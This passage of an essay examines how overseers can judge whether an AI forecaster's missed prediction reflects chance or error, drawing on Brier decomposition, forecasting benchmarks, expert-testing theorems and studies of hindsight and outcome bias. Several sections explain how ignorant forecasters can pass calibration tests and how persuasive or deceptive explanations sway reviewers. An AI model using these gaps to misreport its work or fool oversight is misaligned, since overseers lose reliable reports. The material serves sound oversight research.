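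Uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.20 here, comes closest to measuring luck, though none of the three terms does so by itself. It is the score that would remain after the forecaster corrected the stated probabilities, and it includes both irreducible chance and the error from not using available facts. For example, a better forecaster might have seen that rain was almost certain on 50 of the 100 days with a 70% forecast. Apart from sampling noise, chance could account for at most 0.20, and possibly much less.

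A better forecaster on the same questions lowers that limit. For example, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained an LLM to forecast whether announced mergers would go through and tested it on 404 large deals from 2025. They scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that gives good and bad outcomes for shareholders equal total weight. After correcting for reliability, the remaining score was 0.183 for probabilities estimated from share prices and 0.112 for their own system. So at least 0.07 of what looked like chance to someone relying on prices was reducible, although some of it may come from the rough conversion of prices into probabilities.

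Training mostly improved reliability, which went from 0.089 to 0.039 (lower is better), while the remainder barely changed (0.111 before and 0.112 after). Before training, the model separated good deals from bad ones about as well by this measure, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Jajal and colleagues warn that the measure is coarse because they sorted the forecasts into only ten groups.

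Luck also affects the reliability term when groups are small. A perfect forecaster who says 20% on 10 days has an expected reliability term of 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016, which is worse than the flawed forecaster's 0.01 in the table. Paleka and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has a reliability term of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The 10% forecasts look badly calibrated, and would have done so whoever won, because the share of winners among five favourites can only be 0% or 20%, both 10 points from the forecast. The informed forecaster still has the better (lower) full Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, because the gain in resolution is larger than the loss in reliability. An overseer who looked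 only at calibration would choose the uninformed forecaster.

### Comparing forecasters on the same question

A surprising outcome affects everyone who forecast the same question, so an overseer can compare the AI's forecast with the others. If four forecasters with the same information gave a 60% chance of rain when the AI gave 20%, that is evidence that the AI had made an error before it rained. If they all gave about 20%, chance becomes a more plausible explanation for the miss.

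It also helps to compare forecasts made with different amounts of information. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight AI models 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026, with and without tools for searching material published before that date. One question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without search, the models gave this a probability between 0.60 and 0.83. The bank raised the rate. With search, the models found a split vote at the bank and signs of rising inflation, and none gave a hold more than 0.30. The forecasts made without search were reasonable given what the models knew, but a forecaster with access to the news could have avoided most of the surprise.

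Comparing forecasters works badly when they may all have made the same mistake. Another question was whether Disney's live-action "Moana" would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability between 0.72 and 0.99, with or without search. Searching didn't help because it returned an industry consensus well above $56.6 million. Some models also found lower forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. The film took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast.

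Wang and colleagues present this as a case in which the public consensus was wrong. It overestimated the takings, but that doesn't show whether the forecasters made a mistake. They were all predicting the same weekend, so every estimate would be too high if audiences stayed away for reasons nobody could have known, or if everyone had overrated the appeal of remakes. Counting the forecasters who were too high does little to show which of these happened. A record of earlier films would be more useful, since it would show how often openings fall below every forecast and whether remakes do so more often. The miss is also much stronger evidence against a model that gave the actual outcome a 1% chance than against one that gave it 28%.

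A similar problem affects the benchmark's count of shared failures. On 28 of the 287 questions, no model did better than a constant forecast of 50%. But even a perfect forecaster does worse than that constant forecast whenever the less likely outcome happens. If all eight models had correctly given a probability of 80% on 140 questions, the less likely outcome would still have happened on about 28 of them. The count alone therefore doesn't show that the models made 28 mistakes.

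The research logs are better evidence in some cases. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September. With web search alone, four models put the chance between 0.50 and 0.75, but the launch didn't happen. At least two of them had relied on a launch window relayed on social media, even though the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of the year or later. A reviewer could have spotted this error in August, without knowing the outcome, so it is a much more convincing explanation for the miss than a cause found afterwards.

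Strong AI models may also share weaknesses. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models data from the early part of 50 simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast a range of future values. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. The more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy across 27 models, because they recognised the exponential growth and set the top of their range too high. The same pattern appeared in real data on Covid-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. When values grew linearly and then crashed, the more capable models did better. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

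An overseer who compared one leading model with several others on such a question might find that they closely agree and accept that the miss was due to chance. This is an inference, since Merrill and colleagues didn't test overseers. But they found that scores on yes-or-no questions can hide the problem. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the distant future but worse scores when forecasting a range of values.

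### A count of causes for 100 bad misses

Developers often want to know what share of their system's misses have a fixable cause. In the merger study, Jajal and colleagues took the 100 forecasts with the largest squared errors and had GPT-5 assign a main cause to each:

| Main cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| Important context missing, out of date or incorrect | 60 |
| Important fact in the prompt, but underweighted | 20 |
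| Right risks identified, wrong probability | 17 |
| Outside shock that nobody could plausibly have anticipated | 3 |
| Invented fact | 0 |

GPT-5 had no category for a sound forecast followed by the less likely outcome, so its labels don't show that 97 of the 100 misses were errors and only 3 were bad luck. Bad luck doesn't require an outside shock like a war or an epidemic. A shareholder vote can go the other way by a small margin. GPT-5 had to put such a case in some category, and "wrong probability" was probably the easiest fit.

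Choosing the worst errors for review makes it harder to tell bad luck from a bad forecast. Suppose a perfect forecaster had correctly given a 90% chance of a good outcome in each of the test's 1,115 forecasts. About 111 would have missed, each with a squared error of 0.81. The 100 worst errors would all have been due to bad luck, but GPT-5 would still have had to name a cause for each one.

The real forecasts varied in confidence. The largest squared errors come from the most confident forecasts, and confident misses are more likely to be mistakes rather than bad luck. The worst 100 therefore probably contain a larger share of mistakes than ordinary misses do, so the 60% figure shouldn't be applied to a typical miss. The system also forecast most deals on several dates, so one surprising deal may account for several of the 100.

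GPT-5's task also required knowing the outcome, since it had to say what led to each miss. Most large mergers have some discouraging facts, such as an unhappy shareholder, and some encouraging ones. Anyone who knows that a deal collapsed can look for the discouraging facts and conclude that the forecaster should have had them. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias), and an AI classifier may well do the same.

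Some of the cases are still convincing. The system gave a 98% chance of success to a deal that failed, without having seen that two-thirds of shareholders had to accept the offer. It gave an 81% chance to another deal that failed, without knowing that a shareholder with more than 30% could block it. It gave a 7% chance to a deal that succeeded, because its prompt described the deal as an unsigned rumour when the companies had formally announced it that day. These facts were public when the system made its forecasts, and a specialist would have wanted them whatever the outcome.

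Finding out how much missing context explained would require running the same review on 100 equally confident forecasts that turned out well. If 60 of those also lacked an important fact, missing context wouldn't distinguish the misses from the successes. Hiding the outcomes from the reviewer would also help. Jajal and colleagues report neither check.

A developer can also add the missing fact and rerun the forecast. Jajal and colleagues did something similar with one example deal, which the system gave an 82% chance. When they edited the prompt to say that a major shareholder opposed the deal, the forecast fell to 54%. Adding rumours of financing trouble lowered it only to 81%. A large change shows that the fact affected the forecast, but not that the new forecast is right.

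The study has its own evidence that some causes found in hindsight were real enough to improve later forecasts. The developers had an AI investigate how each past deal turned out, and used its findings to choose which earlier facts the training examples should emphasise. Without this step, the error score on new deals rose from 0.151 to 0.183. But the developers did this for successful deals as well as failed ones. They also blended each outcome with the market's probability, to avoid treating it as if it had been certain. Without this blending, the error score rose to 0.181.

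### Running the same world again

The best way to tell whether a 20% forecast was right would be to rerun events many times from the moment of the forecast, which is possible in a simulation. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) builds a forecasting test from Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The test pauses each game at turn 60 and gives the AI a written report on it. The AI then answers questions about the next 30 to 210 turns, such as whether one civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount. The simulation continues, and the AI receives a score.

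The saved game can be copied and changed. In one test, the developers switched a civilisation's government to a republic and let the altered world run on. This answered a "what if?" question of a kind that real history never answers.

So far, though, the benchmark scores each forecast on a single outcome, so luck affects the scores just as it does for real forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, nine selected models had average Brier scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.313, but these figures don't show how close 0.220 is to the best possible score. Lee and colleagues propose addressing this in future work by running the same saved game many times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the game's chance events) and scoring forecasts against how often each event happened.

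Suppose an event happens in 44 of 200 such replays. Its probability from that saved state is then about 22%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A forecast of 20% was about right and a forecast of 60% was too high, even if the event happened in the original game. An overseer could use these frequencies to directly check a claim that a forecast missed by chance, and a reward rule could use them too.

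Replay could also test causal explanations. If an AI blames a civilisation's defeat on an empty treasury, the overseer could add gold to the saved game, run it 200 times, and see whether defeats become rarer. One altered run wouldn't be enough, because the edit can change the sequence of random numbers, and that can change the outcome even if the gold itself makes no difference.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this plan in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, also with Freeciv. They ran each of 92 saved positions eight more times with new seeds, which together with one earlier rerun gave nine possible futures per position. They used these futures to estimate how well a forecaster could do with complete knowledge of the game's state, but still scored the AI models on single outcomes. No published benchmark seems to have scored AI forecasts on replay frequencies yet.

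Even so, their estimate comes closest to measuring luck and error separately. On questions about events, a forecaster with complete knowledge of the saved game could improve on simple reference forecasts, mostly base rates, by about 0.108 on the Brier score. The best model improved on them by 0.025, and the game's randomness does not explain the difference of about 0.08.

Not all of this gap is the models' fault, because a replay starts from the complete saved game while the AI sees only a report. The report leaves out some facts that the game stores, such as how one civilisation feels about another. Two games could produce the same report even though war breaks out in 60% of replays of one and 5% of replays of the other. An AI that can't tell them apart should give a figure in between, which would look wrong against the replays of either game. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a detailed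 manual and tools for calculation. This helped greatly on some tasks, but on events its improvement was 0.021, no better than the best models achieved without help. Much of the remaining gap may be due to information missing from the report. To judge a forecaster fairly, the developers would have to replay many games consistent with the same report.

Nine futures are also too few to judge an individual forecast. If the true probability is 20%, the share of nine runs in which the event happens will typically be off by 13 percentage points. And replays can differ from the original game for technical reasons. Li and colleagues found that reloading a saved game made the computer players reconsider their form of government, which changed how often governments fell.

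*ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids these problems by starting with a formula that fixes the probability of each outcome, then generating written cases from it on topics such as credit risk. Because the formula gives the exact probability for every case, no replays are needed. But the cases follow fixed templates, and a forecaster that does well on them may not do well on questions about a merger or a war.

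### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Outside simulations, the overseer has only forecasts and outcomes, and a series of theorems in economics and statistics shows that these can prove little about a single forecaster. In the theorems' setting, a forecaster states the chance of rain every day and then sees whether it rains. A tester announces in advance a rule that uses the forecasts and the weather to decide whether the forecaster passes. Under this rule, an expert who states the true probabilities must pass with high probability, whatever those probabilities are.

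Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run. The forecaster has to choose partly at random, because any fixed method could fail: it might rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and be sunny whenever it was above. A successful method tracks how often it rained after each forecast. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 40% and too rarely after forecasts of 41%, the forecaster picks randomly between the two, and the errors tend to cancel out.

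*The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result to every fair test that ends after a fixed number of days. If a true expert passes with probability of at least 95%, an ignorant forecaster can also pass with at least that probability, whatever the weather. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature chose the probabilities of rain by a random method that the forecaster knew, the forecaster could work out the overall chance of rain each day, state it, and pass as a true expert would. So for every method nature might use, there is a reply that succeeds at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a single random strategy, which requires no knowledge of the weather, succeeds at least 95% of the time against all of nature's methods.

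*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) covers tests with no fixed end. An ignorant forecaster can pass these too, as long as the decision to fail a forecaster depends only on the forecasts and weather up to that day. Some tests do catch ignorant forecasters, but they require the forecaster to state what it would predict after events that haven't happened yet.

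The theorems prove that a strategy exists, but it may be hard to compute, and they don't show that today's AI forecasters use one. The ignorant forecaster may be no more useful than one who gives the town's average chance of rain every day. The tester might try to fail such a forecaster by demanding a Brier score below, say, 0.1, but if the weather were a series of coin tosses, a true expert would score 0.25 and fail too. A fair test has to allow for the possibility that the events were unpredictable, and an ignorant forecaster can exploit that.

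The overseer can avoid this difficulty by comparing two forecasters, provided that one of them knows the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster says 20% every day for 20 days and another says 60%, and it rains on 4 of them. Each rainy day favours the 60% forecaster by 3 to 1, and each dry day favours the 20% forecaster by 2 to 1. Together, the 20 days favour the 20% forecaster by 2¹⁶ to 3⁴, or about 809 to 1. This is much stronger evidence than the one rainy day at the concert, which barely changed the overseer's mind.

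The ignorant forecaster can't raise its odds on average, whatever it forecasts. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the ignorant forecaster says *q*, rain multiplies the odds in its favour by *q*/*p*, and a dry day multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The average multiplier is *p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1, so the chance that it ever leads the true expert by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) used this kind of comparison to show that a tester can identify the informed forecaster in a limited time, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts on almost every day. Sandroni's argument fails here because the ignorant forecaster can no longer pass by stating the overall chance of rain. The true expert knows the actual probabilities and will do better.

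Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a version that an overseer could use more directly. It checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, suppose it rained on about 20% of the days when one AI forecast a 20% chance of rain and another forecast 60%. The overseer has then learned which AI to trust when they disagree.

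The guarantee depends on having an informed forecaster to compare with. If two AIs learned from the same data and make the same forecasts, comparing them can't reveal a mistake they share. If neither is informed, the odds only show which was less wrong. An overseer therefore gains most from a rival forecaster with different sources and methods, and should record both sets of forecasts before the outcomes are known.

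## How people judge explanations of what happened

An overseer who reviews a single miss often has little to go on except the AI's explanation. After the rainy concert, the overseer might prefer the story about the warm sea to the chance explanation because the story names a cause, sounds more confident, or has more detail. Psychologists have much better evidence for some of these preferences than for others. They have also found that knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement before they read any explanation.

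### Hindsight

The classic evidence is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read the same 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about what had happened, and told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had happened. On average, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

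Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the probability people gave the outcome rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If an overseer's judgement shifted by the same factor, a 20% chance of rain (odds of 1 to 4) would look in retrospect like a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2), so a sound forecast of 20% would look too low.

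Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an overseer who has seen the rain might consider the warm sea important, but might have overlooked it on a dry day.

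Some of this shift could be reasonable, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff accepted that, but his next two experiments weaken this defence. In the first, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. In the second, he asked 94 others to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had said. The probabilities still rose by 9.2 and 8.7 points. In the second experiment, students who knew an outcome also gave more reasons for their answers than students who didn't.

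FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three replication attempts with mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The large successful replication is a good reason to take hindsight bias seriously, but the size of the effect for an overseer is unknown. It might be smaller if the overseer can see that 10 of 50 runs produced rain, because Fischhoff's students had no such figures.

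People misremember their own forecasts too. In another study, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An AI's logs prevent this mistake about the AI's forecast, but not about the overseer's own opinion of it. Overseers who want to know later whether 20% seemed sensible to them at the time have to write down their opinion before the concert.

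### Blame for bad luck

People judge a decision partly by its result, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Psychologists call this outcome bias. The cleanest test in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) used roulette. Forty students rated the decisions of a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300, on a scale from −30 (inexcusable) to 30 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey told the students that a fair wheel would settle the gamble and that the man had no more relevant information than they did.

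Students rated the man's decision 7.5 on average when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. That gamble loses one time in five, so losing it was exactly as surprising as the rain at the concert. The students already had a complete and true explanation, that he lost by chance, and they still marked him down for losing. Over four such pairs of gambles, the average gap was 9.9 points. The gamble's outcome affected ratings even when he turned it down and took the $200. Students gave that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

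An overseer could therefore accept that a miss was due to chance and still rate the AI poorly for it. This is an inference, because the students rated decisions, not explanations, but the roulette experiment is closer than most to the overseer's situation.

Baron and Hershey also tested whether people would hand over control. They asked 111 students, all taking Baron's own course on thinking and decision making, to imagine another student who chose between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching after a red card was a slight mistake, because that card suggested that the unknown deck was mostly red. Switching after a black card was right, so a student who lost both times had decided better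 than one who won both times.

The participants trusted the winner more. Of those who read that the student had won, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and 1 became less willing. Of those who read that the student had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of the participants didn't change their minds.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of Baron and Hershey's medical cases with 692 people online. A man with a heart condition has an operation that kills 8% of patients. Each participant read only one version of the case. When the physician had chosen the operation, people rated the decision 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, on a scale from −3 to 3, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had chosen it, the difference was 0.77 standard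 deviations. These effects are large, but the case is harder to interpret than roulette because participants could suspect that the physician knew something about this patient beyond the 8% figure. A death would then be real evidence of a bad decision.

Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count doesn't seem to prevent outcome bias. In the replication, 44 people said that the outcome should not affect their evaluation, but they still rated the successful operation higher (1.71 against 0.96). Most participants saw nothing wrong with counting the outcome, and the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale for whether they should take it into account. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, by contrast, seven of the eight students asked had said that it should not count. Warning overseers about outcome bias may therefore do little, since some will agree that outcomes shouldn't count but be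 influenced by them anyway, and others will think that outcomes should count.

A miss should lower an overseer's confidence somewhat when the AI's reasoning is partly hidden. In the earlier example, the odds that the forecast was sound fell from 9:1 to 3:1. Outcome bias is any loss of confidence beyond what the evidence justifies. Outcome bias may also depend on what people are judging. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether lucky and unlucky results change how ethical a decision seems, and its main analysis did not reproduce the original finding.

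### Detail

The best evidence on what people like in an explanation comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions about world politics and often wrote a short rationale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 of these rationales, all for yes-or-no questions. The forecasters wrote them before the outcomes were known, so the rationales justify forecasts rather than explain misses.

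Karvetski and colleagues listed sixty reasoning patterns, such as using past cases to estimate a probability, relying on gut feeling, and expressing extreme confidence. GPT-4o scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely appeared and combined the rest into a single quality score, weighting them to best predict accuracy on a separate set of forecasts. They measured a forecast's accuracy by how far its Brier score beat that of the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question.

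The quality score had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and .51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) Much of the gap is due to luck, which partly cancels out over many questions.

For 5,190 of the rationales there were also at least three human ratings each. The raters were other forecasters in the tournament who had answered the same questions, and they scored each rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5 against a checklist of good forecasting practice. Here is how both measures compared with accuracy, along with the results from a second dataset:

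| Rationales | Measure of accuracy | Human ratings | Model-scored patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| Tournament | Forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| 2025 questions | Single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| 2025 questions | Forecasters | .33 | .46 |

In the tournament, human ratings of the rationales barely predicted which forecasts would be accurate. The ratings were much more closely related to length, correlating at .62 with the square root of the word count, while accuracy correlated with it at −.03. Raters also liked rationales with many checkable facts (.64), which was more sensible, since those rationales tended to accompany better forecasts. But when Karvetski and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the ratings, length had the largest weight.

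The comparison between human raters and GPT-4o was unfair, though. GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability, while the raters saw only the text. The raters therefore couldn't check whether the rationale agreed with the probability, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight in the main analysis. GPT-4o's scores were also combined using weights fitted to past accuracy, and the raters' ratings were not. An overseer who sees both the probability and the explanation might do better than these raters.

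In the second dataset, readers rated the helpfulness of 42,809 rationales for questions that resolved in the summer of 2025. People did slightly better than the model-scored patterns on single forecasts. Readers again preferred longer rationales, and their ratings had a correlation of .53 with the square root of the word count. So the evidence that people like long explanations is much more consistent than the evidence that they are poor judges of forecasts.

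Forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate over a season (.24), so length helps a little in deciding which forecasters to trust, but hardly at all in deciding which of a person's forecasts to trust. The study didn't test the effect of padding a short rationale, so the correlations don't prove that extra words alone would have raised the ratings. Long rationales may have contained something useful that the sixty patterns missed.

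An overseer may find "20% was right, and the one-in-five outcome happened" less convincing than a story about sea temperatures and storm tracks, because the story is longer and contains more facts. An honest AI can make its explanation somewhat more convincing by reporting how many runs produced rain, how often it rained after its past 20% forecasts, and which measurements were available. It is not known whether that would be enough to match a causal story.

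Raters were better at spotting bad rationales than at choosing among decent ones. In the tournament data, accuracy rose with ratings within the lowest-rated third of rationales, but not detectably within the middle or top third. Raters also disagreed a great deal, with an average correlation of .33 between pairs who had read at least 100 of the same rationales. So an overseer can probably reject a very poor explanation, but the choice between two decent ones may depend heavily on who the overseer is.

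### Confidence

In 2018 the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished between uncertain advice and advisers who sound unsure, which people tend to confuse. People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but did not hold it against advisers who gave a numerical probability or said that one result was more likely than another. This suggests that people will not necessarily think less of an honest forecaster who attributes a miss to chance.

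An overseer may therefore judge an AI poorly if it says "I don't really know what happened, these things are hard to predict", and much more favorably if it says "the chance was 20%, and I would give the same figure again", even though both explanations attribute the miss to chance. Gaertig and Simmons studied advice about uncertain events, not explanations of misses, so applying their work here is a guess, though a fairly natural one.

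The tournament data are consistent with this in one respect. One of the sixty patterns GPT-4o was told to look for was "wallowing in uncertainty", in which a forecaster "laments that the situation is too complex to give an accurate forecast". Karvetski and colleagues predicted that people who did this would be worse forecasters, but they were slightly better (r = .12). The relation stayed positive in an analysis that included word count and the other patterns, so it isn't just a result of good forecasters writing more. The correlation is small and concerns forecasters over a whole season, so it doesn't show that admitting uncertainty makes a particular forecast more trustworthy. But these data give an overseer no reason to treat such admissions as a sign of incompetence.

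Rationales that included extremely confident claims, such as that something would or would not happen or that the result was nearly certain, tended to go with worse forecasts. In the analysis of the rated rationales, this pattern had the largest weight of any in predicting accuracy, and that weight was negative. Its weight in predicting the human ratings was close to zero, so the raters neither rewarded overconfidence nor penalized it much.

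Other research explains why people might turn away from a good forecaster in an unpredictable field. In 2020 Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti reported that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to forecasting error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one matters more to them than the same difference between two bad forecasts. People therefore often choose riskier methods, which have some chance of being almost exactly right, even when those methods do worse on average.

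Suppose one method of predicting concert attendance is always wrong by 10 people, and another is exactly right a third of the time and wrong by 18 the rest of the time. The second method has the larger average error, 12 against 10. But if someone's annoyance grows with the square root of the error, which is one simple form of diminishing sensitivity, they will prefer the second method, because it causes an average annoyance of ⅔ × √18, or 2.83, against √10, or 3.16, for the first. If the errors are squared, as in the Brier score, the second method scores more than twice as badly as the first (216 against 100).

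In a field with a lot of irreducible chance, even the best possible method is rarely almost exactly right. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, an AI that forecasts 20% will always miss by at least 20 percentage points, whereas one that forecasts 0% will look perfect four times out of five. If overseers bring this preference for near-perfect forecasts to their reviews, the honest forecaster will be at a disadvantage before anyone offers an explanation. However, Dietvorst and Bharti studied how people choose between forecasting methods, not between explanations.

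### Explanations written by AI

The tournament's rationales came from people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. They recruited 320 people online. Each person made 20 judgements, either about whether someone's income was above a certain level or about whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Everyone saw basic facts about the individual and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, while the rest saw no explanation.

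The explanations had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's decisions, but they did change how often people followed the AI. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect (p just under .09). The increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

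Marusich and colleagues then compared how much people relied on GPT-4o when it was right and when it was wrong. People relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones in every condition, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the finding holds, it would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not improve accuracy.

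Surprisingly, a plain, neutral explanation won the most agreement, so an AI doesn't seem to need a salesman's tone to persuade people. Watching for pushy language therefore wouldn't protect overseers from a calm account of how the warm sea fed the storm.

Marusich and colleagues also cite two results relevant to overseers. In their own 2024 experiment, people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain an AI's prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone, which favors forecasters who state their uncertainty. But Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

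All of these participants judged predictions before they learned the answer. An overseer reviewing a miss already knows that the forecast looked wrong and wants to know why. The experiment did not test what persuades people to accept an explanation of a failed prediction.

### Causes against chance

The claim that people prefer a cause to chance matters most for the overseer but has the least direct support. In the tournament, GPT-4o found causal reasoning in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%, which hints at such a preference. But this shows what people write, which may differ from what they approve of, and causes come to mind more easily than base rates. Fischhoff's students gave more reasons once they knew an outcome, but he did not offer them chance as an alternative.

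Raters in the tournament, however, tended to give lower marks to rationales that reduced a complicated situation to a simple story, and those rationales did go with worse forecasts. So people can be suspicious of tidy explanations. They may be less suspicious once they know the outcome and the tidy story fits it, as theorists have reasons to expect. The tournament didn't test this, because its raters judged each rationale on its own, without an outcome to compare it with.

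No published experiment seems to have asked overseers to choose between chance and a causal story as the explanation for an AI's missed forecast, in a case where the experimenters knew which was true. The studies above each cover part of this. The roulette students knew that chance was responsible but had no other explanation to choose. The tournament raters compared explanations of forecasts before the outcomes were known.

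Such an experiment looks feasible with saved games. Replaying them can show whether an AI failed to foresee a civilisation's defeat because of chance or because it overlooked a real cause, such as an empty treasury. For each game, overseers would read one explanation that blames chance and another that blames an overlooked cause, then choose one. Both explanations would be the same length and written with equal confidence.

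If overseers chose the treasury explanation in most of the games where chance caused the missed forecast, neither detail nor confidence could explain their preference for causes. The experimenters would also have to count how often overseers accepted chance in the games with a real error, since overseers who always chose chance would get a perfect score on the first kind of game and miss every mistake. The experimenters could then make one explanation longer or more confident in some games to measure how much each feature adds to the preference. A further group could judge the same forecasts before learning whether the civilisation was defeated, to measure how much of the preference comes from hindsight.

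## Why the best-fitting explanation can beat the true one

An overseer with no special liking for causes, detail or confidence can still prefer a false story to chance by choosing the explanation that best accounts for what happened. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) builds a theory of persuasion on this habit. In the theory, a persuader and a listener know the same facts. The persuader can't hide or change them, and can only propose an interpretation. The listener compares it with their own and adopts the one with the better fit, meaning the one that gives the facts the higher probability.

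### Five start-ups

An investor wants to know how likely an entrepreneur's next start-up is to succeed. The entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. In fact, the entrepreneur's θ has never changed. A persuader who wants the investor to invest claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count.

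To find the fit of each reading, average the probability of the record over all values of θ:

Same rate throughout: ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%

New rate after two failures: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%

The persuader's false reading fits five times better than the true one, so the investor adopts it. With this starting point, *s* successes in *n* attempts give a predicted chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. The true reading uses all five start-ups and gives 4/7, or 57%, while the false one uses only three and gives 4/5, or 80%.

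Extra flexibility can make the fit worse. If the record is just two failures, a single constant rate gives it a probability of 1/3, while a separate rate for each start-up gives it 1/4. The persuader wins here because they chose where to put the change after seeing the results.

A listener who follows this rule will still reject some stories. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor, Pat, who believes that 20% of managed funds are good. Pat thinks a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns in a given year and a bad fund has a 25% chance, so he expects high returns 35% of the time. A fund has high returns, and a broker claims that only good funds ever do. Pat rejects this claim because it implies that high returns happen at most 20% of the time. The most favourable story he will accept is that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time, which matches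 his 35%. Accepting it raises his estimate of the chance that the fund is good from 43% to 57%.

Bayes' rule implies that if a reading makes a conclusion *k* times as likely as the listener thought before seeing the facts, its fit is at most 1/*k*.

### Why luck leaves room for false stories

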